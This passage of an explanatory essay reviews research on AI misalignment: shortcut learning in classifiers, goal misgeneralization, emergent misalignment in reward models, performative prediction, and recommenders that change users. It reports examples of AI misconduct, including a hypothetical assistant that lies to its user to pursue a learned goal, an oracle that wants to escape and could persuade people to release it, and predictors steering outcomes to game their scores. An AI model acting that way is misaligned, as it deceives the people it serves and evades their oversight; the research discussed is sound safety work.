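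Anyone who excuses the health score because people picked its target should excuse sycophancy in a generative model for the same reason. Developers chose to reward chatbots for approval, much as the health software's developers chose to predict cost. Training could produce flattery whether or not the chatbots' developers wanted it.

A badly chosen target may be easier to find and correct in a predictive system. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the health model's objective, so they could see that it was cost. Twitter kept its weights in a short list, separate from the code, and could change them without retraining its prediction models. A chatbot's reward model is usually another neural network, trained on many people's judgments, so developers can't find a line in it that rewards agreeing with the user. But this difference comes from how developers specify the objective, and a recommender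 trained against a reward model, such as OneRec, has the same problem.

A poorly chosen target also can't explain goal misgeneralization. The agent that followed a bot through the colored spheres in the wrong order had learned the wrong goal even though its training reward was correct.

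## Whether classifiers learn the wrong goal more readily than generative models

A classifier can learn something other than what its developers meant it to learn from its labels, even though it takes no actions and collects no rewards. If classifiers do this more readily than generative models trained on the same data, the distinction between predictive and generative AI would matter for misalignment even when developers choose the right target. A few experiments have compared the two directly, but interpreting them requires first deciding whether a classifier can have a wrong goal at all.

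### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. In the best-known example, an agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which it runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. It had learned to run right, which had always earned the same reward as reaching the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

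Their formal definition has two parts. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its behavior must still look like the pursuit of some goal. To judge the second part, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) × prior(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) × prior(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

p_agent is the probability of the path if an agent were trying to earn a reward, averaged over the rewards it might be after. It is compared with the probability of the same path if a mechanism were following a rule with no aim. If p_agent is larger on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues tested this method on simulated paths through a small maze. When a path led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced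 it. When the path came from a program that had memorized one route and got stuck after starting elsewhere, the probability was 7%.

A component that only predicts a number can also learn to track the wrong thing, as one did in the CoinRun agent. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which used the screen image to estimate the reward still to come. The critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. It had also learned a different proxy from the actor. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran on through it all 114 times.

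The 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues also covers classifiers. It applies when a system in a new setting fails at the intended task but succeeds at another task that also fits its behavior in training. The system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do that task well.

One of their examples is a simple program that ranks flights for a customer called Alice. It gives each flight a score by adding up weights for price, stops and night travel, and it learns the weights from flights that Alice has chosen before. Alice dislikes all three, and stops most of all. The table shows one of her past choices, with prices in arbitrary units:

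| Flight | Score with Alice's real weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with the learned weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstop, at night, price 7 (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first, so her choice doesn't show which set is right. But the program with the learned weights would rank expensive night flights higher if it were given several nonstop flights. The program only ranks options, yet anyone can read its wrong goal from its weights.

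Generative models can fail in this way too. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten sample conversations in which a computer asked for the two unknown numbers in a sum before answering. When the researchers then asked Gopher for 6 + 2, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples were equally consistent with asking only for missing numbers, as intended, and with always asking something, which is what Gopher had learned to do.

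### A classifier that reads the background

Waterbirds is a standard test for image classifiers. It contains pictures of waterbirds, mostly against water backgrounds, and landbirds, mostly against land. A classifier can label most of the pictures correctly using only the background. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut because it predicts the correct label in the training data but not in general.

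Medical classifiers also learn shortcuts. Shah and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. Another system predicted pneumonia more often in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Shah and colleagues interpret both as goal misgeneralization, in which the classifiers learned to detect rulers and hospitals.

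Langosco and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to the bird classifier, which labels each picture separately and so produces no sequence of actions to examine. The hypotheses "it is trying to label backgrounds" and "it follows a fixed rule that labels backgrounds" predict the same labels, so the choice between them depends only on the priors. Langosco and colleagues see a similarity between their agents and models that rely on unreliable features, since both perform competently in training and fail elsewhere. But they think it is difficult to distinguish a wrong goal from a lost ability in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples.

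The bird classifier probably qualifies under Shah and colleagues' definition, because it succeeds at telling water from land, a task that also fitted its training data. There is also evidence that such classifiers remain capable of the intended task. Kirichenko and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that retraining only the last layer of a network on balanced data could stop it relying on a shortcut, so the rest of the network must already have contained useful information about the birds.

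Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, is more cautious. A cancer classifier that detects rulers does so competently but fails to diagnose cancer, so its wrong goal looks like a lack of ability. Hadshar adds that nobody can tell from behavior alone whether a system has learned a goal or only a rule of thumb, and that systems with badly wrong goals are unlikely to be deployed because they work poorly. Whether they work poorly enough for developers to notice depends on the tests. A shortcut like detecting rulers works well on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, so a developer who used only those would see nothing wrong.

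Accuracy below chance is one sign that a classifier has learned the wrong thing and not merely failed to learn. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a standard classifier scored 32.2% on the hardest group of pictures in Waterbirds, where guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. It did worse than guessing because the background often led it to the wrong label. The agent that followed the wrong bot through the spheres likewise did worse than one that moved at random.

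Still, a classifier without a goal cannot look for new ways to achieve one, and that ability is the most dangerous feature of a misaligned agent. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call. The assistant has learned to pursue restaurant meetings, so it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. A classifier that had confused meetings with restaurants would only mislabel some meetings. Classifiers could do serious harm if people acted on their wrong labels, as in cancer diagnosis, but they would not look for ways around people's objections.

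### Why modeling the whole input might help

Discriminative classifiers learn shortcuts partly because training puts little pressure on them to improve once a shortcut works. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose the background alone lets it give 99% to the correct label for most bird pictures. The penalty on each is then about 0.01, and the pressure to change is also small because it is proportional to 1 − p. The classifier therefore learns little more from these pictures, even though they contain plenty of information about the birds. Exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, still carry a large penalty, but there are few of them and a big network can memorize them one by one.

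A generative classifier has to learn what everything in the picture looks like for each label, including the feet, the feathers and the background. It cannot learn only the background, because there is always some way to make the training pictures more probable. Li and colleagues tested this on online comments instead of pictures, measuring how strongly individual examples influenced a model during training. In the discriminative model, the influence of the typical comments soon vanished, and that of the exceptions eventually declined too. In the generative model, both kinds continued to influence training about equally.

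Learning about every feature does not mean relying on every feature equally. Suppose a generative classifier has learned the following probabilities and, like the spam filter described earlier, treats the features as independent:

| Feature | Waterbirds | Landbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the background | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Webbed feet | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A picture shows a bird with webbed feet on land. The likelihood of this combination is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 for a waterbird and 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for a landbird. If both kinds of bird are equally common, the probability that the bird is a waterbird is 84%. The feet outweigh the background because they match the label more consistently.

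The advantage disappears if the shortcut is the more consistent feature. If the classifier recognized webbed feet less reliably, so that the figures were 0.90 and 0.10, the probability of a waterbird would fall to 32%, and the classifier would classify the bird by the background. With unlimited data, a discriminative classifier would learn to weigh these two features in the same way. Any difference in practice comes from limited data and from what each kind of training lets the model ignore.

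### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on five public benchmarks, four of images and one of text. For text, they ran a language model once with each label, as described earlier. For images, they added random noise to a picture and had a diffusion model estimate the noise given each label. They chose the label with the smallest average error over about 100 noise patterns per label.

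They compared this with standard discriminative training and with three methods designed to resist shortcuts. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a classifier, finds the examples that it gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight when training another. The researchers tuned every method on ordinary accuracy, so none of them benefited from advance knowledge of the shortcut. The table gives accuracy under the hard conditions, such as waterbirds on land or tissue samples from a new hospital:

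| Benchmark | Hard condition | Standard training | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst combination of bird and background | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair color) | Worst combination of hair color and gender | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | New hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
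| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five benchmarks, but its lead varied widely. It beat the best discriminative method by 46.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and by only half a point on CelebA. The 12.5-point lead on Camelyon would matter to a hospital buying software to examine tissue slides, but someone sorting portraits by hair color, the CelebA task, could get nearly the same result from a discriminative method that balances the classes.

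On ordinary test data, the generative classifier also did better than standard training on Waterbirds, Camelyon and FMoW. It did slightly worse on CelebA (91.2% against 92.4%) and much worse on CivilComments (79.8% against 90.6%). A website that used the generative classifier to moderate comments would make about twice as many mistakes overall, but 8 fewer per 100 comments in the worst group.

The image comparison is less clean than it looks in the table. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Li and colleagues also tried larger discriminative networks, but these did not close the gap. The diffusion model also worked on compressed pictures, produced by an encoder already trained on other images. When Li and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple compression method fitted only to the benchmark's pictures, accuracy on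 the hardest Waterbirds group fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still far above the discriminative result of 32.9%, but the encoder accounted for more than a third of the lead. On the two other benchmarks they checked, CelebA and Camelyon, the simpler method worked better than the encoder.

The best-controlled test used CivilComments. Li and colleagues trained the same language-model architecture, with the same number of parameters, in three ways:

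| What the model learned to predict | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Only the last of these is a generative classifier in Ng and Jordan's sense. Its 26-point lead in the worst group can't come from architecture or size, but the discriminative version was an unusually weak baseline. A different discriminative network, used in the main comparison, reached 53.3% with standard training, which reduces the lead to 8 points.

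The model in the middle row is the most relevant to chatbots, because a chatbot also reads a question and then predicts the answer. That model learned to generate comments as well as label them, but it resisted the shortcut no better than a model that learned only the labels, so learning to produce text is not enough. Li and colleagues describe today's language models as discriminative when they complete code or solve reasoning problems, and suggest the reverse approach as future work. Their result favors a particular way of classifying, which few commercial systems use and which they say takes too much computation to be practical for images.

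### When each approach wins

To find out when the generative approach helps, Li and colleagues invented data whose properties they could control. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and three kinds of feature:

- The core feature equals y plus random variation with standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut equals y × B in 90% of examples and −y × B in the rest, where B sets how conspicuous it is.
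- About a thousand further features are pure noise.

One experiment compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a bell-shaped cloud of points to each class. When σ was 0.15, the core feature was enough to classify almost every example. The generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after training on as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had been trained on thousands.

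The result reversed when they raised σ to 0.6. The core feature alone would now give the wrong answer about 5% of the time, which is still better than the shortcut's 10%. Yet the generative method did worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary data and when the shortcut failed. Even with a reliable core feature, the winner depended on the data:

| Data | More accurate on ordinary data | More accurate when the shortcut fails |
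|---|---|---|
| Little noise | Discriminative | Discriminative |
| Moderate noise and a conspicuous shortcut | Discriminative | Generative |
| A lot of noise | Generative | Generative |

Li and colleagues place CelebA and CivilComments in the middle row, Waterbirds and FMoW in the bottom row, and Camelyon between the two rows. None of their five benchmarks falls in the top row. Researchers built these benchmarks to expose shortcuts, so the empty top row may reflect the choice of benchmarks more than the data most companies have.

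Other comparisons have also found that neither approach is always better. In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) found that generative classifiers learned faster but ended up less accurate when data were plentiful. The generative classifiers were substantially better when the task changed, for instance when new classes appeared. In the 2025 experiments by Kasa and colleagues, the results also depended on model size. The discriminative classifier was best in single-layer networks once it had enough data, while two of the generative approaches did better in twelve-layer networks when data were scarce.

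### Reward models and emergent misalignment

Shortcuts are a mild form of misalignment, so comparing how readily the two kinds of model learn to prefer harm would be more informative. That comparison is possible with research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident after training language models to write insecure code.

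In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested whether it also happens in reward models, which score other models' answers. Engineers usually build a reward model much as they built HaloGuard 2.0, by replacing the part of a language model that produces words. The replacement, called a scalar head, converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Researchers can therefore train the reward model and the underlying language model on the same data.

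Puri and Prakash created 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions and 1,000 to financial questions. In each pair, one answer was sound and the other plausible but harmful, and the training label marked the harmful one as better. In one example, a parent says a two-year-old has just had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer tells the parent to have the child seen that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush.

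They trained two open reward models on each dataset, one built from Llama and one from Qwen, along with the language models underneath them. The language models learned in two ways. Imitation training showed them only the harmful answers. Preference training, by a method called direct preference optimization, used the full pairs. The reward models and the preference-trained language models both minimized a penalty of the same form:

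penalty = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and r is an answer's reward. In a reward model, r is the output of the scalar head. In preference training, r is β × ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer)), where π(answer) is the probability that the language model gives the answer, π₀(answer) is that probability before training, and β is a constant.

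The researchers then tested every model on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice, including legal, career and relationship advice. A different AI model had written these pairs, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognizing the original author's style. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the harmful answer:

| Base model and training data | Language model before training | After imitation | After preference training | Reward model before training | Reward model after training |
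|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 0% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 0% | 95.5% or 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 0% | 95.7% |

For the Llama reward model with financial data, the paper gives 95.5% in the table that compares reward models with language models and 97.6% in the table of results by type of advice. The second figure is probably correct, because the results for the eight types average 97.6%. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.

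The reward models were worse in every row, and excluding the type of advice used in training barely changes this result. For Llama with medical data, the shares become 86.0% for the reward model, 53.9% after imitation and 66.6% after preference training.

As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the reward models to prefer the politer of two sound answers in 1,000 medical pairs. After this training, Llama preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5% of the test pairs and Qwen in 7.3%, so most of the effect came from the harmful content rather than from narrow training itself. The control models still preferred some harmful answers, possibly because their training rewarded hedging and the harmful test answers contained more of it than the sound ones.

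### Why one number may be easier to reverse

The scalar head may explain the reward models' vulnerability. The network represents each answer as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The score depends on the arrow's length and its angle to a fixed direction in the head, and it is positive when the angle is below 90°. In the original Llama reward model, the angle averaged about 78° for sound answers and 93° for harmful ones. The arrows were about 145 units long, so the average scores were roughly 30 and −7.

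Narrow training brought the angles for harmful and sound answers closer together. After medical training, harmful answers lay at about 89° and sound ones at 90°, giving scores of about 2.6 and 0. The politeness control brought the angles almost as close but left sound answers ahead by 1.2°. When the angles are this close, a shift of a degree or two reverses the ranking. The angles also converged before the ranking reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the medical model's angles had moved most of the way together, but it still ranked the harmful answer higher in only 8% of pairs.

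Preference training didn't squeeze the language models' representations this way. In Llama, it moved sound and harmful answers further apart. A language model's preference also depends on the probability of every token in an answer rather than on a single reading at the end. These differences fit the idea that the form of the output matters, but Puri and Prakash have not shown that the squeeze is necessary for the reversal. They propose testing this by training a reward model that is forced to keep its original gap between scores.

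### How fair the comparison is

Before medical training, the language models already favored the harmful answer in nearly a quarter of pairs, whereas the reward models never did. The reward models therefore look even more vulnerable when measured by change. Medical training moved the Llama reward model by 87.6 percentage points and the language model by 29.4 or 42.0. But the reward models had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs, and the language models had not. That training taught them to separate good answers from bad ones, and reversing a distinction that a model already draws sharply may be easier than creating one. If so, the earlier training, not the scalar head, would explain the reward models' greater vulnerability.

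The scoring methods differ too. A reward model's score is its normal output. For the language models, Puri and Prakash calculated each answer's average log-probability per token and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher. Common words and a familiar style can make an answer probable regardless of approval, which may be why even the untrained models seemed to favor harm so often.

This measure could also miss part of the effect of preference training, which rewards a change from the model's starting point. Suppose a harmful answer starts 0.3 behind the sound one and training narrows the gap by 0.2. The model has learned what the training rewarded, but the pair still counts as a preference for the sound answer because the harmful one remains 0.1 behind. Counting how often the harmful answer gained on the sound one would have matched the training objective more closely.

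When the language models wrote answers to Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, the models trained by imitation gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time. The models trained on preferences gave none in 800 attempts, even though the Llama versions assigned higher probability to harmful advice than to sound advice in about 70% of the test pairs. A model can evidently assign higher probability to harmful text and still not write it.

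The reward models also preferred harmful answers less often outside ordinary advice. On pairs of answers to the same eight questions, the Llama reward models preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. The Qwen models did so 24% and 51% of the time. On the safety part of a standard benchmark, the four reward models lost 6.6 to 12.2 points but still usually chose the safe answer.

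Work by Li, Dai and colleagues may explain this pattern, although it covers only language models. They found that after harmful training, models gave more "evil" answers to questions that were closer to the training data, with closeness measured inside the model before that training. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Puri and Prakash's main test used requests for advice, like their training data, so it probably shows the effect near its strongest.

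### A comparison with mixed results

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids several of these problems. It compares pairs of reward models trained from the same starting language model, on the same data and with the same penalty. In each pair, one model produced the reward through a scalar head, while the other calculated it from the probability of the whole answer, using the formula from preference training. The experiment was run on six language models, three times each.

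The model with the scalar head usually ranked ordinary test answers more accurately, and it performed better when the researchers paraphrased the answers or translated them into another language. The probability-based model relied more on the particular words, in effect using them as a shortcut. Training it to favor one answer might not raise the reward of a paraphrase and could lower it, because the paraphrase consists of different tokens. On new subjects such as mathematics and code, however, the probability-based model did as well or better.

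Razin and colleagues also showed that a probability-based model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, which rules out a natural explanation for the weakness. They trained both kinds of model to recognize routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The probability-based model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the scalar-head model, but it could not generate a single valid route.

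A third design asks a language model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. In tests, it behaved much like the scalar head, even though its score comes from a generated word. The important difference was whether a design scored an answer as a whole or added up the probabilities of its words. A buyer could not tell which from the output, because all three designs return a number.

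The experiments therefore support a narrow version of the claim that classifiers learn the wrong goal more readily. Discriminative models relied more on shortcuts in Li and colleagues' five benchmarks, and reward models took on a preference for harm more completely than language models in Puri and Prakash's tests. But all of Li and colleagues' models were classifiers that returned labels. Puri and Prakash compared reward models' scores with language models' probabilities, and the one time they looked at written answers, the language models' apparent preference for harm mostly did not appear. This evidence could help a company choose between two ways of building a moderation filter, but it would not help a regulator compare a credit score with a chatbot.

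## When a predictor gains by changing what it predicts

The models in those experiments learned from fixed datasets, which their answers could not change. Many predictors in everyday use affect what they predict. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts which articles people will click. The recommender can become more accurate by learning more about its readers, or through choices that make them easier to predict, such as ones that drive away everyone with unusual tastes. The second would be specification gaming, and it could happen in a system that only makes predictions.

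### Forecasts that influence their own accuracy

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because people would react to any forecast that carried enough authority. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem back to him. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about.

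Some performative predictions are self-fulfilling. If a platform predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person becomes more likely to watch it. Other predictions are self-defeating, such as when a navigation service reports that a road is clear and drivers then fill it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose price predictions affect what houses sell for.

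In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can often be accurate even when people react to it. After a forecaster announces probability p for an event, the event's actual probability is R(p). If R has no sudden jumps, R(p) = p for at least one forecast, so that forecast is accurate even though people have read it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a modern version of this result but adds that such accurate predictions are often undesirable.

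Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's estimate of the chance of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula they chose for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. An honest AI could therefore leave the bank fairly safe by forecasting 10% or probably ruin it by forecasting 90%.

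Rewarding accuracy can also make honesty unprofitable. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true probability is q, the average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is, which is greatest when q is 50%. A forecaster who can't influence q can reduce the penalty only by moving p closer to q, so the penalty encourages honesty. But one who can influence q can also reduce the second term by making the event more predictable.

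Suppose that a forecast of 30% would come true, and that each percentage point added to or taken off the forecast moves the true risk by half a point in the same direction:

| Forecast | True risk | Error, (p − q)² | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0% | 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.15 |

The false forecast gets the lower penalty, and in this case it also happens to help the bank. If the honest forecast had been 70%, the predictor would get the lowest penalty by announcing 100%, which would raise the true risk to 85%. The predictor lowers its penalty by pushing the bank toward whichever outcome was already more likely.

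Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best score is almost never the honest one. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that make the gap between these forecasts as small as they like, but the rules weight accuracy at some probabilities vastly more than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small gap. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs simpler rules that remove the incentive to manipulate, though under narrower assumptions about how forecasts affect events.

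These results describe a forecaster that accounts for its own influence, but many training methods don't produce one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two routes to accuracy "learning" and "steering". Developers usually fit a model to recent data, deploy it, collect new data and refit it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a two-step cycle in which the model changes the data, which then change the model. Each new fit treats the latest data as fixed, so it rewards only learning.

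Retraining of this kind can still lead to a bad outcome. In the bank example, a forecaster that kept announcing the most recent true risk would drift toward 10% from any starting point below 60%, and toward 90% from any starting point above it, even though nothing in the training favors a bank run. By contrast, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops algorithms that minimize a model's error after deployment, taking into account the model's effect on the data, so steering that reduces error counts as success.

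### Answers that nobody reads

The most worrying case is an oracle, a very capable AI that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is far more intelligent than people, wants to escape, and could write at least one answer that would lead them to release it. They look for a way to get useful answers from it anyway.

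Their solution is to reward only the answers that nobody reads. After the oracle produces an answer, a random event occasionally hides it from everyone. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle accordingly. When the answer is not hidden, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone sees it. The oracle therefore cannot gain by influencing readers, and it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its prediction. LawZero's consequence-invariant training has a similar aim.

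Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict what companies would have earned without a published forecast, so its published forecasts were wrong. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the design doesn't reward the network for finding it.

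This kind of inaccuracy is useful in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to turn out false, because they intend to prevent the disasters predicted.

The design works only for questions that an automatic system can check. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, people would have to carry out the treatment whenever the answer was hidden. They also couldn't ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer was hidden, because the first oracle might predict what they would do after reading the second one's answer. Its forecast would then no longer describe a world that no oracle had influenced.

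Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth" oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". A single word cannot contain a persuasive argument for releasing the oracle, which is a good reason to think output form matters. But a short answer can still be self-fulfilling. If an oracle names the stock that will rise most and investors rush to buy it, the oracle has partly caused the rise.

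Short answers can also mislead people who use predictions to choose between actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the predictor reports both chances honestly, the user picks the first action. If it says that the first has only a 20% chance, the user picks the second. The predictor then gets a better average score for its honest forecast of 25%, because the second action's result is easier to predict than a coin flip.

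Hudson's remedy is to use two predictors and score each by how far it beats the other. Steering the user toward a predictable action helps both predictors equally, so neither gains. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to influence the user's choice if both predictors have the same information. In a small simulation with eight possible actions, the method also produced better decisions than ordinary training that took account of the predictor's influence.

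### Whether training finds the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a predictor learns to influence what it predicts without being asked to. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a change can be good. An effective collision alarm, for example, makes collisions rarer, as its designers hoped.

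Krueger and colleagues describe three ways an incentive can relate to a learner:

- An incentive is present if the behavior would improve the learner's performance.
- It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behavior more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

A news recommender has an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict than others. If its training objective covers only the current click, the incentive still exists but may stay hidden. Even if a different training method reveals it, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it never learns which articles drive people away.

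Krueger and colleagues built tests to separate these possibilities, making them so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. In one, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. If the model ignores its influence on the numbers, its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, which we can call the lever, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step.

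For a number with an average of zero and a variance of v, predicting c gives an average squared error of v + c². Predicting just over 0.5 for the lever therefore adds about 0.25 to the error. In return, it removes the whole variance of the other number at the next step. If both variances are 1, the average errors per step are as follows:

| Strategy | Error on the lever | Error on the other number | Total |
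|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero for both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Predict just over 0.5 for the lever | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Steering lowers total error whenever it removes more than 0.25 of variance. Ordinary training almost never produces steering, because each step adjusts the model to reduce only the current error. The current variance depends on what the model predicted earlier, so the later benefit of steering doesn't affect the adjustment. The adjustment therefore pulls the prediction for the lever back toward zero.

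The result changed when Krueger and colleagues kept the same measure of accuracy but added population-based training, which trains many models at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. If one model happens to predict more than 0.5 for the lever, its later errors are smaller, so the method copies it. Large populations often failed the test this way. They are more likely to contain a model that steers by accident, and frequent selection gives such a model more chances to spread.

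Another test showed that steering can emerge without this outer loop of selection. A program chooses between two moves, called "cooperate" and "defect", and its reward depends on its present and previous moves:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. The researchers set the program to maximize only the immediate reward, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperating stands for steering, since it gives up some reward now to get more later.

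The program used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. In 3 of the first 5 runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It failed in 10 of 30 runs, a set that included the first 5. The program tends to repeat its last move, so its estimates are based largely on cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. As a result, it overestimates the value of cooperating as a single move.

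The failure occurred only when the researchers set the starting state by hand and gave the program an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without those conditions, the program always learned to defect. The test still suggests that making a system short-sighted may not prevent manipulation, because a system can act as if it were planning ahead when its training has only picked up a correlation.

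Krueger and colleagues also tried a defense they call context swapping. They trained several learners in separate copies of the same environment and repeatedly moved them between copies. A learner that gave something up to improve its environment would leave the benefit to its successor. In both kinds of test, context swapping reduced steering almost to the level of ordinary training, although programs in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

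### Recommenders that change their users

The same researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page made readers more interested in its subject, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. A small neural network predicted what each reader would click, and its predictions determined the top article. The researchers trained 20 recommenders separately and compared them with another 20, from which they repeatedly selected the most accurate.

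Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made them change their readership and the readers' interests faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. Above 60% accuracy, the selected recommenders changed their audiences more than equally accurate ones trained without selection, and below 60% they changed them less. This suggests that a recommender has to be competent before it can gain from changing its audience, so a test on an early, weak version could miss the problem.

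Context swapping did not reduce the changes here. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable for this setting because the audiences soon diverge, and a recommender that suits one may not suit the next.

Live experiments like those at Kuaishou and Yandex can act as a similar outer loop, since they help companies choose recommenders by how much people use them. This loop is much slower than the simulated one and compares fewer versions, so it has fewer chances to find a successful manipulation.

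Training already rewards some recommenders for long-term engagement, so they don't need an outer loop. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering as manipulating people's opinions through recommendations to increase later engagement. They say a recommender exploits the opportunity to tamper if, in at least one situation, it chooses differently than it would have learned to if its recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. Influencing people doesn't by itself meet this test, since every recommender does that.

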